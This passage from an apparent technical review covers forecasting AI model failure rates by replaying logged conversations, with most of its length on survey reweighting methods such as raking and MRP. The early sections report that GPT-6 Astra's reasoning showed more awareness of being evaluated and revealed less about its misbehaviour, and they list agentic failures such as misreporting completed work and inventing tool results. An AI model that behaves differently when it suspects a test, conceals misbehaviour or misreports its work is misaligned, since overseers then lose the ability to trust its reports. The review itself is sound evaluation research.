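This advantage is harder to keep when the model acts as an agent, reading files, running programs and sending requests over a network. Evaluators can't run an unreleased model on live systems, since it might do the damage they are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools, on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to the coding agent Codex. The simulator could consult the original transcript, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions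 of network services. A judge model then saw a real and a replayed continuation of each task and had to pick the real one. The judge picked the replay 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, where 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart.

For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, the figure was 42.6%. A newer model acted as judge, so the replays may not have become less realistic. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports another warning sign. Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced the original traffic, so part of the gap between 9.6% and 0.76% may come from Astra's greater tendency to suspect a test. According to a reply under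 the forum version of Williams and colleagues' paper, odd events can also prompt such suspicion, such as a tool error or a file that has changed since the model last read it. Simulated tools could easily create more of these events.

In that replay, Astra drew 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 tasks, against 73 for Sol. The difference held up when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion. This is only partly reassuring, because OpenAI also found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did.

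These replays include only tasks whose files OpenAI could reconstruct, and only tasks from its employees, who probably use a coding agent differently from its customers. OpenAI treats the results as a signal about internal risk, not as a measure of safety in external use. The replays did predict more serious misbehaviour from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, and monitoring of Sol's internal use later showed an increase of similar size.

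### WildChat as a public stand-in

Outside evaluators have no access to a company's logs, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat for each of three models. Their forecasts missed the real rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent logs. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

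This is better than one might expect from data that were two to three years old and came from volunteers on a website for programmers. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories to see whether WildChat rates reflect a particular model's peculiarities or only show that some failures are always more common than others. Within each category, they ranked the models by their WildChat rate and by their rate in real use, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.57 on average. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at about the rate seen in real use, although no user in 2023 could have encountered that behavior.

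The forecast errors are still very large for a risk guarantee. In Sheahan and Carroll's data, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outside evaluator who forecast a failure rate of 0.1% for the assistant in the running example would have to allow for a real rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. The forecast would have to be below about 0.04% for the evaluator to be reasonably sure that the real rate was under the 0.4% limit.

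The forecasts were far worse for the six categories most relevant to agents, such as misreporting completed work or inventing tool results. Sheahan and Carroll report errors there about 37 times as large as in the other categories. A few very large errors probably inflate that figure, because the average error across all the misalignment categories, including these six, was only a factor of 3.6. The forecasts were weak here because most of the sampled WildChat conversations were too short to give a model much opportunity to misreport a long task. About two-thirds had no more than two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

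Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Without it, the average error for misalignment rose modestly, from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the grader needs to know what the model believed.

Public prompts let researchers compare models from different companies on the same requests, which private logs can't do. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings of these models were nearly identical. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that Petri's overall scores may themselves depend largely on everyday faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. This explanation is more cautious than the conclusion that ordinary chats can predict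 dangerous behaviour, and it seems at least as likely.

### People the replay cannot see

All the accuracy figures for OpenAI's logs compare a forecast from filtered traffic with an outcome from traffic filtered the same way. Both leave out users who don't share their data and the other groups that Williams and colleagues excluded. A perfect score would therefore show only that the method predicts the filtered traffic, not whether it works for everyone else.

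In the running example, the current assistant fails in 0.34% of logged conversations and in 0.71% of all conversations. Suppose the company replays its log with a new model and forecasts that failures will halve, to 0.17%. After release, it grades the new log and finds exactly 0.17%. But the people who opted out account for a tenth of all use, and the new model may still fail in 4% of their conversations, just as the current one does. The true rate would then be about 0.55%, well over the 0.4% limit, even though the forecast matched the log. Weighting the replayed conversations to match known totals for all users might bring the forecast closer to the true rate, but only if the missing people resemble some of those in the log.

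The same grader produces both the forecast failure rate and the observed one, so the two can agree even if the grader misses half of all failures. Showing whether either rate is right requires a separate check, such as having people read a sample of the replies.

Users also change their behaviour when a new model arrives. The old log contains no requests for things that the old model could not do, and the old model wrote the earlier replies in each prefix. The extra replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations captures some of this adaptation, since people wrote those messages to GPT-5.4. But it covers only the second and third weeks after a fairly similar model was released, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the results would hold after a step change in what a model can do.

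Replaying a single turn reveals least about harms that build up during a conversation. Suppose the new assistant is warmer than the old one, and the heavy support users in the running example stay for 45 replies per conversation instead of 30. If each reply is as likely to fail as before, the share of their conversations with a failure rises from 2% to about 3%, and the share of all conversations with a failure rises from 0.51% to about 0.67%. The failure rate per reply stays at about 0.06%, so replaying single turns would show no change.

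In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts. But they were forecasting the share of bad replies, which hardly changes in this example. Their single-turn replays also did badly on encouragement of emotional reliance, the category closest to the example. They predicted a slight fall for GPT-5.4, but the rate rose to two and a half times its old level. Changed conversations may have contributed to that error, but they cannot explain all of it, because the forecast was too low by a factor of three and changed prefixes never accounted for more than a factor of about 2.5.

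OpenAI also runs tests in which a simulated user responds to the model over a long conversation. In the tests on self-harm, 85.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with the company's policies, compared with 97.7% for GPT-5.4. The simulated users are deliberately adversarial, so these figures do not estimate how often the model fails with real people. To learn how real people adapt, a company could first release the new model to a small random share of its users and compare the length of their conversations with everyone else's. The company can count replies without reading them, so this comparison could include people who keep their conversations out of the log.

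## Reweighting logged traffic to known user totals

A replay can use only logged conversations, and the log may contain the wrong mix. Evaluators can correct the mix with usage totals that include unlogged conversations, giving more weight to the kinds of conversation the log has too few of and less to the rest.

### Post-stratification

The first test in the running example included too few people seeking support. To correct this, the evaluators divide each group's share of actual use by its share of the test, then multiply the group's failures by the result.

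| Kind of use | Share of test | Share of actual use | Weight | Failures found | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General work | 70% | 50% | 0.71 | 7 | 5 |
| Students | 25% | 30% | 1.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Health or emotional support | 5% | 20% | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| All | 100% | 100% | | 22 | 51 |

Weighting raises the estimate from 0.22% to 0.51%, the true rate. The match is exact only because the evaluators happened to find the expected number of failures in every group. In a real test, the weighted estimate would vary more by chance than the unweighted one, because 40 of the 51 weighted failures come from ten conversations.

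Survey researchers call this post-stratification, because they sort the cases into groups, or cells, after drawing the sample. If the target population has $N_j$ conversations in cell $j$, and the assistant failed in a share $\bar{y}_j$ of the sampled conversations in that cell, the estimate is

$$\hat{y} = \frac{\sum_j N_j\,\bar{y}_j}{\sum_j N_j}.$$

The weights depend on who is in the sample, not on how the assistant performed. Sarig and colleagues point out that researchers can therefore use one set of weights for many outcomes.

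With a real log, the work goes in this order:

1. Choose variables that predict both whether a conversation gets into the log and whether the assistant fails in it.
2. Find totals for those variables from a source that includes the unlogged conversations.
3. Sort the logged conversations into cells, using the same definitions as the totals.
4. Weight each cell by its share of the target population divided by its share of the log.
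5. Merge cells that contain very few logged conversations with cells where the assistant fails about as often, and weight again.
6. Compare the weighted log with totals that played no part in the weighting.
7. Repeat all of this for each period, with new totals.

### Choosing the variables

Weighting by a variable can reduce bias only if the variable is related both to whether users are included and to how often they meet failures. Little and Vartivarian (2005) show this for survey averages in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?* If Android users share their data less often than iPhone users but meet just as many failures, weighting by phone removes no bias and makes the estimate somewhat less precise. Little and Vartivarian conclude that a variable's relationship to the outcome matters more than its relationship to inclusion.

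Weighting can also make an estimate worse. A log might contain too many night-time conversations, which raises its failure rate, and too few from people who guard their privacy, which lowers it. Weighting by time of day would remove the first error and leave the second, so the estimate could end up further from the true rate.

*For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) provides the most useful evidence on which variables to weight by. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, compared answers from over 30,000 interviews with members of online panels that anyone could join with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys. The unweighted answers were off by 8.4 percentage points on average. Weighting by age, sex, education, race and region reduced the average error to 7.6 points. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical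 identity reduced it by another 1.4 points on average. The best combination still left an error of 6 points, about 70% of the original.

The choice of method mattered much less. Elaborate techniques never beat simple raking (described below) by more than 0.3 points on average. Sample size also mattered little, since the best result with 8,000 interviews was only 0.2 points better than with 2,000. Adding variables helped most when they were closely related to the question. On measures of political engagement, demographic weights alone reduced the average error of 22.3 points by 2.9, and adding the political variables reduced it by 11.7 in total. For questions about personal finance, adding the political variables made the estimates slightly worse.

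An AI company that weights its log only by age and country is probably using a weaker form of reweighting. What people ask for and how long they stay are likely to predict failure better, and neither is in a census. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different styles and dropped the rewrites that changed the meaning. Because it dropped more questions at some difficulty levels than at others, it grouped them by how well models had scored on the originals and weighted each group back to its original share. A company could similarly group conversations directly by predicted risk of failure, if its privacy terms let it run the predictor on unlogged conversations too.

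### Finding totals that include everyone

A total taken from the log leaves out whatever the log leaves out. Billing records give the number of people on each plan, and server records can give conversations by country, hour and number of replies. Neither shows what people talked about, so the company could ask a random sample of all account holders, including those who have opted out of data sharing, what they use the assistant for.

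Such a survey counts people, but the company's limit applies to conversations. If the evaluators used the survey's shares of people as their totals, they would get the rate per person (0.38% in the example) instead of the rate per conversation (0.51%). They must first multiply the number of people in each group by the group's average number of conversations per person, which they can get from the account records.

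Some users won't answer the survey, so the company can first weight the responses to match its account records, then use the corrected shares of each kind of use as totals for the log. Errors in the survey carry over to these totals. If the survey misses heavy users, the totals will be too low for the kinds of use common among them.

Totals may also have to come from several sources. Mercer and colleagues wanted census demographics together with party, ideology and religion, which no single survey contained. They combined several surveys and used a statistical model to fill in the missing answers, creating an artificial population with every variable. An AI company that links billing data to survey answers this way should disclose that its totals rely on a model.

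### Thin cells and raking

Every added variable splits the cells further, until some contain few or no conversations. Evaluators then have to merge cells, and the estimate depends on which ones they combine. In the example, merging students with general work would barely change the estimate, from 0.51% to 0.50%. Merging students with people seeking support would create a cell with 15 failures in 3,000 conversations and half of all use, and the estimate would fall to 0.30%. The support cell is the most tempting to merge because it is small, but it also contains most of the failures.

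Post-stratification also needs the size of every combined cell. A company may know that 20% of conversations involve support and that 70% come from the free plan, but not how many come from free users seeking support. Raking needs only the separate totals. It matches the sample to one variable, then to the next, and goes round again until the changes become negligible. For the 10,000 tested conversations, it could go like this:

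| Step | Support, free | Support, paid | Other, free | Other, paid | All support | All free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test sample | 200 | 300 | 4,800 | 4,700 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Match kind of use | 800 | 1,200 | 4,042 | 3,958 | 2,000 | 4,842 |
| Match plan | 1,157 | 698 | 5,843 | 2,302 | 1,854 | 7,000 |
| Match kind of use again | 1,247 | 753 | 5,739 | 2,261 | 2,000 | 6,986 |
| Match plan again | 1,250 | 749 | 5,750 | 2,251 | 1,999 | 7,000 |

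The first step multiplies support conversations by 4 and the others by 0.84. This leaves 4,842 free-plan conversations where there should be 7,000, so the second step multiplies free-plan conversations by 1.45 and paid ones by 0.58. That moves the support total slightly off its target. After two rounds, both totals are within one conversation of their targets. A support conversation now has a weight of about 6.2 if it came from a free user and 2.5 if it came from a paying one.

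Raking corrects the totals but keeps the sample's relationship between the variables. Here, support seekers in the sample were less likely than other people to be on the free plan, and they still are after raking. If 1,700 of the 2,000 support conversations really came from free users, we couldn't tell from the separate totals that the raked estimate of 1,250 was wrong. The error would affect the estimated failure rate if free and paying users had different failure rates. If failures occurred in 3% of free users' support conversations and 1% of paying users', the support group would contribute 0.54 percentage points to the true overall rate, but only 0.45 to the raked estimate.

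### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

An evaluator who sorts conversations by ten topics, 20 languages, three plans, four lengths and four times of day has 9,600 cells, almost as many as there are tested conversations. Merging them by hand is hopeless. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, usually shortened to MRP, replaces each cell's own failure rate with a prediction that draws on all the data:

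$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \operatorname{logit}^{-1}\!\big(\alpha + a_{\text{topic}} + a_{\text{language}} + a_{\text{plan}} + a_{\text{length}} + a_{\text{hour}}\big), \qquad a_v \sim N(0, \sigma_v^2).$$

The function $\operatorname{logit}^{-1}$ turns any number into a probability. Each topic, language and so on has one adjustment $a$, so the model has 41 adjustments instead of 9,600 separate rates. Stan's *Poststratification*, a guide to coding the method, makes the same comparison for a poll with 2,000 cells and 61 coefficients. The evaluator then replaces $\bar{y}_j$ in the post-stratification formula with the predicted rates.

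The spread $\sigma_v$ is estimated from the data and determines how far the model pulls categories with little data towards the average, which statisticians call partial pooling. For example, a cell with ten health conversations in Portuguese and one failure has an observed failure rate of 10%, but ten conversations are too few to make that rate reliable. If health conversations in general fail at 2%, and the model gives that figure as much weight as 100 conversations, the estimate for the cell is $(1+2)/(10+100)$, or 2.7%. A cell with no conversations would get an estimate of 2%, with no direct evidence to support it.

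The best-known success of reweighting comes from a poll of Xbox users. In *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, Wang, Rothschild and colleagues analysed 750,148 interviews from the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of the electorate, and the raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. To correct for this, they divided the electorate into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. On the day before the election, their national estimate was off by 0.6 percentage points.

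This shows that MRP can correct a very lopsided sample, at least in one election. But the Xbox researchers knew how each person had voted in the previous election, which is one of the best predictors of a vote. AI evaluators rarely know anything comparable about a user. They also have far fewer informative cases. The Xbox data included plenty of supporters of both candidates, whereas the test in the running example has only 22 failures to estimate 41 adjustments. With so few, the model would pull nearly all its estimates towards the average, shrinking even real differences.

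Mercer and colleagues found that complex methods add little to raking, but they did not test MRP, so it may still be worth the trouble. Its main advantage, according to *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025), is that it can use more variables and combinations of variables than standard weighting. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes a version that also uses each cell's estimated chance of inclusion to predict the outcome. That could help with a log if the assistant fails more often in the kinds of conversation people tend to keep private.

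MRP and raking can give different estimates from the same data and variables. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, 46% of whom had kept their surname. After adjustment to the US population, the estimate was 29% with MRP and 26% with raking. Both methods had separate terms for education and decade of marriage and no term for their combination, but raking still matched the population on the combination and MRP did not. Giordano and colleagues found this mismatch by calculating the weight that MRP implicitly gives each answer. An evaluator who uses MRP should run the same check, because MRP does not otherwise show these weights.

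### HUMAINE and the limits of census totals

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes HUMAINE, a large AI evaluation that already combines a multilevel model with population weights. The researchers work for the research panel Prolific and used it to recruit 23,404 people in the US and UK, balanced across 22 demographic groups defined by country, age, ethnicity and politics. Each participant chose a topic, sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns, and said which was better overall and on four narrower qualities. The study compared 28 models in all.

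The statistical model gives each chatbot a general score plus adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Petrova and colleagues then average each set of adjustments separately, using population shares, which they describe as census data. The result therefore cannot reflect, say, a preference found only among older Democrats.

A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's magistral-medium-2506, for instance, came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Some of these differences must be due to chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. But chance probably doesn't explain all of the shift for age, because the shifts for ethnicity were smaller in groups of similar size.

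If preferences vary this much with age, the ranking depends on how much weight each age group gets, and census weights won't match the ages of any particular product's users. People aged 65 and over make up more than a fifth of adults in both countries, but sent only 2.7% of the messages in OpenAI's worldwide figures for September 2026. HUMAINE estimates what all adults would prefer if they all took part. A company that wants to know what its users prefer could keep the data and replace the census shares with those of its own users.

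Reweighting would not change who is in each group, though. People join Prolific to earn money online, so its members over 55 are probably more comfortable with technology than most people their age. A participant who picks a topic for a paid task of about 15 minutes is also in a different position from someone in distress who writes to a chatbot. In any case, HUMAINE provides little evidence about safety, because participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons when asked which model did better on trust, ethics and safety.

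### When the missing conversations differ from the logged ones

All these methods assume that, within a cell, the logged conversations fail as often as the missing ones. Wang and colleagues say it is enough for the sample to be a random draw from the population within each cell, but note that this becomes reasonable only when the cells are fine enough. Giordano and colleagues require the outcome to have the same distribution in the sample and the target once the variables are fixed. They also require overlap, meaning that every kind of case in the target has some chance of appearing in the sample.

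The within-cell assumption does not hold in the version of the running example where half of the support conversations are missing from the log. The assistant fails in 2% of the logged support conversations and 4% of the missing ones. Support makes up 11% of the log and 20% of actual use, so the evaluators give it a weight of 1.8 and the other two groups a weight of 0.9. This raises the estimated failure rate from 0.34% to 0.51%, but the true rate is 0.71%. Weighting corrects the share of support conversations, but it applies the 2% failure rate of the logged ones to the missing ones too.

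The bias that remains after weighting is the coverage formula applied within each cell and added up:

$$\sum_j W_j\,u_j\,(\bar{Y}_{C,j} - \bar{Y}_{U,j}),$$

where $W_j$ is the share of the target population in cell $j$. Here only the support cell contributes, and its contribution is 0.2 × 0.5 × (2 − 4), or −0.20 percentage points.

The usual checks would not reveal this, because the weighted log matches the totals for all three groups exactly. It also matches the rate of the helpline messages described earlier, which appeared in 1% of all conversations but 0.56% of logged ones. Weighting support conversations by 1.8 raises the log's figure to 1%. A company could easily take that as confirmation, but it shows only that helpline messages are equally common in the missing and logged support conversations, whereas the failure rate differs between the two.

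A better variable can sometimes repair the assumption. The missing conversations might fail more often simply because more of them are long:

| Support conversations | Failure rate | Share of logged | Share of missing | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 5% | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| Short | 1% | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| All | | 2% fail | 4% fail | 3% fail |

If the company can establish that half of all support conversations are long, perhaps by linking survey answers to message counts, it can split the support cell by length. The weighted estimate then becomes 0.71%, which is correct. But if the missing conversations fail more often because of what people write in them, splitting by length won't correct the estimate. The company can't tell from the logged data which of these is true.

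*The Global Representativeness Index* (Hadfield and Konya, 2026) lists cells with no logged conversations among the gaps that weighting cannot correct, since there are no conversations to weight. For example, a log without any conversations from minors can't support an estimate for minors.

### Errors particular to logs

Survey respondents usually report their own age or education, but a model usually assigns the topic of a logged conversation, and its mistakes put some conversations in the wrong cell. Suppose a classifier labels one in five support conversations as general work. Even if the company uses the same classifier on all conversations to get its totals, the weighted estimate in the first version of the example falls from 0.51% to 0.45%. This happens because the mislabeled support conversations are now in the general-work cell, where the test still has too few of them.

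A mismatch in definitions can cause a larger error. The Rutgers panel's narrower classifier labeled 10.2% of conversations as health, and its broader one labeled 22%. Weighting the test's support conversations to the first figure would give a failure rate of about 0.33%, which is below the company's limit. Weighting them to the second would give about 0.55%, which is above it.

Evaluators who used labels to draw a sample should keep those labels, even if some prove wrong, because the labels determined each conversation's chance of selection. *RealCompanion* (2026), a benchmark built from real chatbot conversations, permanently records which group the sampler drew each message from. It contains 1,227 messages drawn regardless of whether a good reply required memory of earlier conversations, and 373 chosen because it did. The benchmark reports rates for ordinary traffic only from the first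 set, because the two sets combined would not represent any real population.

Heavy users can dominate a small cell. If one person accounts for three of the ten support failures in the test, a weight of 4 makes those three count as 12, which adds 0.12 percentage points to the estimate. The evaluators should count the people in each cell as well as the conversations. They could also make intensity of use one of the weighting variables, so that a few very active users don't represent everyone who seeks support.

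Reweighting to user totals requires knowing which conversations came from the same person, and accounts don't always show this. Someone with 32 conversations a week spread over four accounts looks like four moderate users, while a family sharing an account looks like one heavy user. These errors can distort totals for people and cells defined by how much each person uses the product, but not totals for conversations.

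Totals can also be out of date. Wang and colleagues took their cell sizes from 2008 exit polls, four years before the election they were forecasting, and still did well because an electorate changes slowly. The mix of requests to ChatGPT changes much faster. When the current mix is uncertain, evaluators can calculate the failure rate for every plausible mix and report the worst. The company in the example planned for a support share between 15% and 25%, so its worst-case failure rate is 0.60%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to votes from LMArena, the chatbot comparison site formerly called Chatbot Arena. On the pooled votes, its method selected one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the method instead optimized for the language group that fared worst, it selected a mixture of four models.

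The new model can also change the variables used for weighting. If the new assistant is warmer, three-quarters of all support conversations might be long instead of half. With the failure rates in the table above, its failure rate in support conversations would rise from 3% to 4%, and its overall rate from 0.71% to 0.91%. An evaluator who weights the new log to the old totals for length would get 0.71% and conclude that nothing had changed. Length is a good variable for correcting who is missing from a log, but the totals must come from the same model and the same weeks as the log. To compare models, evaluators should use traits recorded before the release, such as a user's plan or earlier habits. The Xbox researchers similarly recorded party and ideology before each person's first poll, so that a change of mind about the candidates could not alter the weights.

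### Checking, repeating and software

A single score for how well a sample matches its population is a poor check on an estimate's accuracy. Hadfield and Konya's index adds up the absolute differences between the sample's shares and the population's, halves the sum and subtracts it from 1, so a perfect match scores 1. Seven waves of a global survey about AI, with about 7,500 participants, averaged only 0.34 by country, gender and age. The unweighted test in the running example would score 0.80, on the border between "good" and "excellent" on their scale, even though its failure rate was less than half the true rate. The index doesn't depend on which groups have the failures, and Hadfield and Konya don't present it as a measure of the estimate's accuracy.

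Checking variables that the weights left out is more useful. Meta's *Balance v0.20.0* (2026) shows this with simulated data in which average happiness was 48.5 in the sample and 56.3 in the population. A first set of weights, from a model of who was in the sample, raised the estimate only to 50.3. Weighting again by age and gender together raised it to 55.5. This second step did not include income, and the weighted sample still had far too many people on low incomes, which an evaluator who checked only age and gender would have missed.

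The same release lets users fit weights on one dataset and apply them to later ones, which is convenient but risky for logs. In the earlier case, a more prominent opt-out button halved the support conversations in the log. Reusing last month's support weight of 1.8 would give a failure rate of 0.34%, while refitting would raise that weight to 3.4 and return the estimate to 0.51%. Polls have the same problem. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, found that events during the 2012 campaign changed the mix of people answering polls more than they changed those people's voting intentions.

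Evaluators can use existing software for all of this. The balance package for Python, by Sarig and colleagues at Meta, does post-stratification and raking and reports how closely the weighted sample matches the target. Version 0.23.0 came out on August 4, 2026. In R, the long-established survey package does raking, and R-universe (2026) lists a newer package, weightflow, which chains several adjustments. For MRP, Stan provides a complete program that a statistician could adapt to conversations, and Giordano and colleagues have released code that computes the weight their method gives each case.

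## Importance weights and the growth of variance

Post-stratification gave every support conversation in the first test a weight of 4. Evaluators who know more about each conversation, such as its length, language or full text, can give each one its own weight. Finer weights may remove more bias, but they also make the estimate vary more by chance. When the weights are based on detailed descriptions of the text, the loss of precision can easily outweigh the reduction in bias.

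### Why weighting works

Let $p(x)$ be the share of conversations of kind $x$ in the target population, $q(x)$ their share under the process that produced the sample, and $m(x)$ their failure rate. The failure rate in use is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,m(x) = \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,m(x).$$

The right side is an average over the sampling process in which each failure is multiplied by the importance weight, $w(x) = p(x)/q(x)$. So if we grade $n$ conversations and set $y_i$ to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the average of $w(x_i)\,y_i$ estimates the failure rate in use. Hidetoshi Shimodaira proposed this correction for machine learning in 2000, according to *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026).

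The identity requires a covariate shift, because it uses the same $m(x)$ for both populations, and it requires overlap, because it divides by $q(x)$. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) requires overlap only where the event of interest occurs, since conversations that never fail add nothing to the sum. Evaluators can seldom use this exemption, because they would have to know that conversations they have never seen do not fail.

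Confirming the first condition requires grades from the target population. In *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction*, Lou and Luo (2026) separate errors in the weights from changes in how outcomes depend on the inputs, and point out that these changes cannot be detected without outcomes from the target population.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

With three groups, evaluators can compute each weight by dividing one known share by another. This doesn't work when conversations are described in such detail that almost every one is unique, because there are no shares to divide. Evaluators can instead estimate $p(x)/q(x)$ directly, which is called density-ratio estimation. The simplest method is to train a classifier to tell sample conversations from target ones.

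Suppose the evaluators mix $n_s$ conversations from the sample with $n_t$ from the target. Among those of kind $x$, they should expect about $n_s\,q(x)$ from the sample and $n_t\,p(x)$ from the target. If $\eta(x)$ is the probability that a conversation of this kind came from the target, then

$$\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)} = \frac{n_t\,p(x)}{n_s\,q(x)}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w(x) = \frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{\eta(x)}{1-\eta(x)}.$$

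In the running example, a mixture of 10,000 tested and 10,000 target conversations contains 500 support conversations from the tested sample and 2,000 from the target. A good classifier gives each support conversation a probability of 0.8 of coming from the target, so the odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, which is the correct weight. With only 1,000 target conversations, the probability falls to 200/700 and the odds to 0.4, and multiplying the odds by $n_s/n_t = 10$ gives the correct weight of 4 again.

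The target conversations don't need grades, but the classifier needs the same kinds of information about them as about the sample. For users who opted out, only the account records are available.

The classifier also has to give accurate probabilities, which is harder than sorting cases correctly. *KMM-CP* (2026) notes that the method is sensitive to calibration and can produce highly variable weights when overlap is poor. In an equal mixture, a true weight of 40 corresponds to a probability of about 0.976. If the classifier outputs 0.99 instead, the weight becomes 99. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) shows that logistic regression has the right form when both distributions belong to the same exponential family, such as the normal distributions. Distributions of conversations are not guaranteed to meet this condition.

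A classifier may memorise the cases it learned from and become overconfident about them. To avoid this, *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) divides the data into parts and weights each part with a classifier trained on the others. It also recommends that researchers fix any limit on the probabilities or weights in advance and report it, because an evaluator who has already seen the failure rate could choose a limit that gives the result they want.

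Weights can also be estimated without relying on a single classifier. Kernel mean matching, which *KMM-CP* uses, chooses weights that make the averages of many features in the sample equal those in the target. When the two distributions are very far apart, telescoping estimation builds the ratio through a chain of smaller steps, as *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) mentions. Both methods can give more accurate weights, but neither changes the variance that comes with the correct weights, which can be the larger problem.

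### What the weights cost in precision

For independent conversations with known weights, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x q(x)\,w(x)^2\,m(x) - \mu^2\right) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x p(x)\,w(x)\,m(x) - \mu^2\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the failure rate in use. The sum on the right equals $\mu$ times the average weight of a failure in the target population. A simple random sample from actual use would have a variance of $\mu(1-\mu)/n$. If failures are rare, the weighted sample is therefore worth about $n$ divided by the average weight of a failure.

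In the running example, 78% of failures in actual use occur in support conversations, and the average weight of a failure is 3.35. The 10,000 tested conversations therefore give the same precision as just under 3,000 random ones. Post-stratification raises that number to about 3,030 by removing the chance variation in group sizes. The standard error is 0.13 percentage points, compared with 0.07 for 10,000 random conversations.

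Kish's effective sample size is easier to calculate and much more common. It treats the weights as fixed numbers and supposes that every outcome has the same variance $\sigma^2$, whatever its weight. The variance of the weighted mean is then $\sigma^2 \sum w_i^2 / (\sum w_i)^2$. A random sample of $m$ cases has a variance of $\sigma^2/m$, and setting the two equal gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

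The weights in the example add up to 10,000 and their squares to about 15,170, so Kish's formula gives an effective sample size of about 6,590. That is more than twice the actual effective sample size for estimating the failure rate. The formula effectively divides 10,000 by 1.52, the average weight of conversations in actual use. But the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on the average weight of failures, which is higher because most failures occur in the group with the largest weight.

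In *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) trace the formula's use in simulation and find that its derivation relies on several rough approximations. One of their objections is that it ignores the outcome, even though the same weights can work well for one question and very badly for another. In their simplest example, the sampling and target distributions match, so every weight is 1 and the effective size is $n$, however rare the event. Similarly, a random sample of 10,000 conversations has a Kish size of 10,000 even when only one in 10,000 conversations fails, but the standard error of the estimated failure rate is then about as large as the rate itself.

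Kish's formula can also underestimate the effective sample size, because its result can never exceed $n$, while a well-designed weighted sample can be more precise than a random one of the same size. Elvira and colleagues consider this limit the formula's worst flaw. If the evaluators had tested equal numbers from the three groups, the formula would have given about 8,770. The sample would actually have been worth about 13,900 random conversations for estimating the failure rate, because it contained so many from the group where the system fails most often.

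### When the important group is thin

Suppose the test had contained even fewer support conversations, with shares of 74.5% general work, 25% students and 0.5% support.

| | First test | Thinner test |
|---|---|---|
| Support conversations tested | 500 | 50 |
| Weight of each | 4 | 40 |
| Kish's effective sample size | 6,590 | 1,150 |
| Worth for the failure rate | 3,030 | 320 |
| Standard error | 0.13 points | 0.40 points |
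| Chance of seeing no support failures | About 1 in 24,000 | 36% |

The assistant fails in 2% of support conversations, so the thinner test should contain one such failure on average. If results in the other groups are typical, the weighted estimate is 0.11% with no support failures, 0.51% with one, and 0.91% with two. The estimate is right on average over many tests, but the company runs only one. There is a 36% chance that this test will contain no support failures, leading the company to conclude that the assistant is comfortably within its 0.4% limit.

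That conclusion would also look more precise than it is. If none of the 50 support conversations failed, the evaluators would calculate zero variance for that group and report a standard error of about 0.03 points for the whole estimate, when the true standard error is 0.40 points. They can guard against this by considering how few support conversations they tested. By the exact binomial limit, zero failures in 50 tests is compatible with a failure rate of nearly 6%.

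Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, derive a minimum for the standard error of weighted estimates that makes this limit explicit. If a part of the target with share $\alpha$ has share $\beta$ in the sample, and outcomes there have a standard deviation of at least $\sigma$, the standard error is at least

$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}},$$

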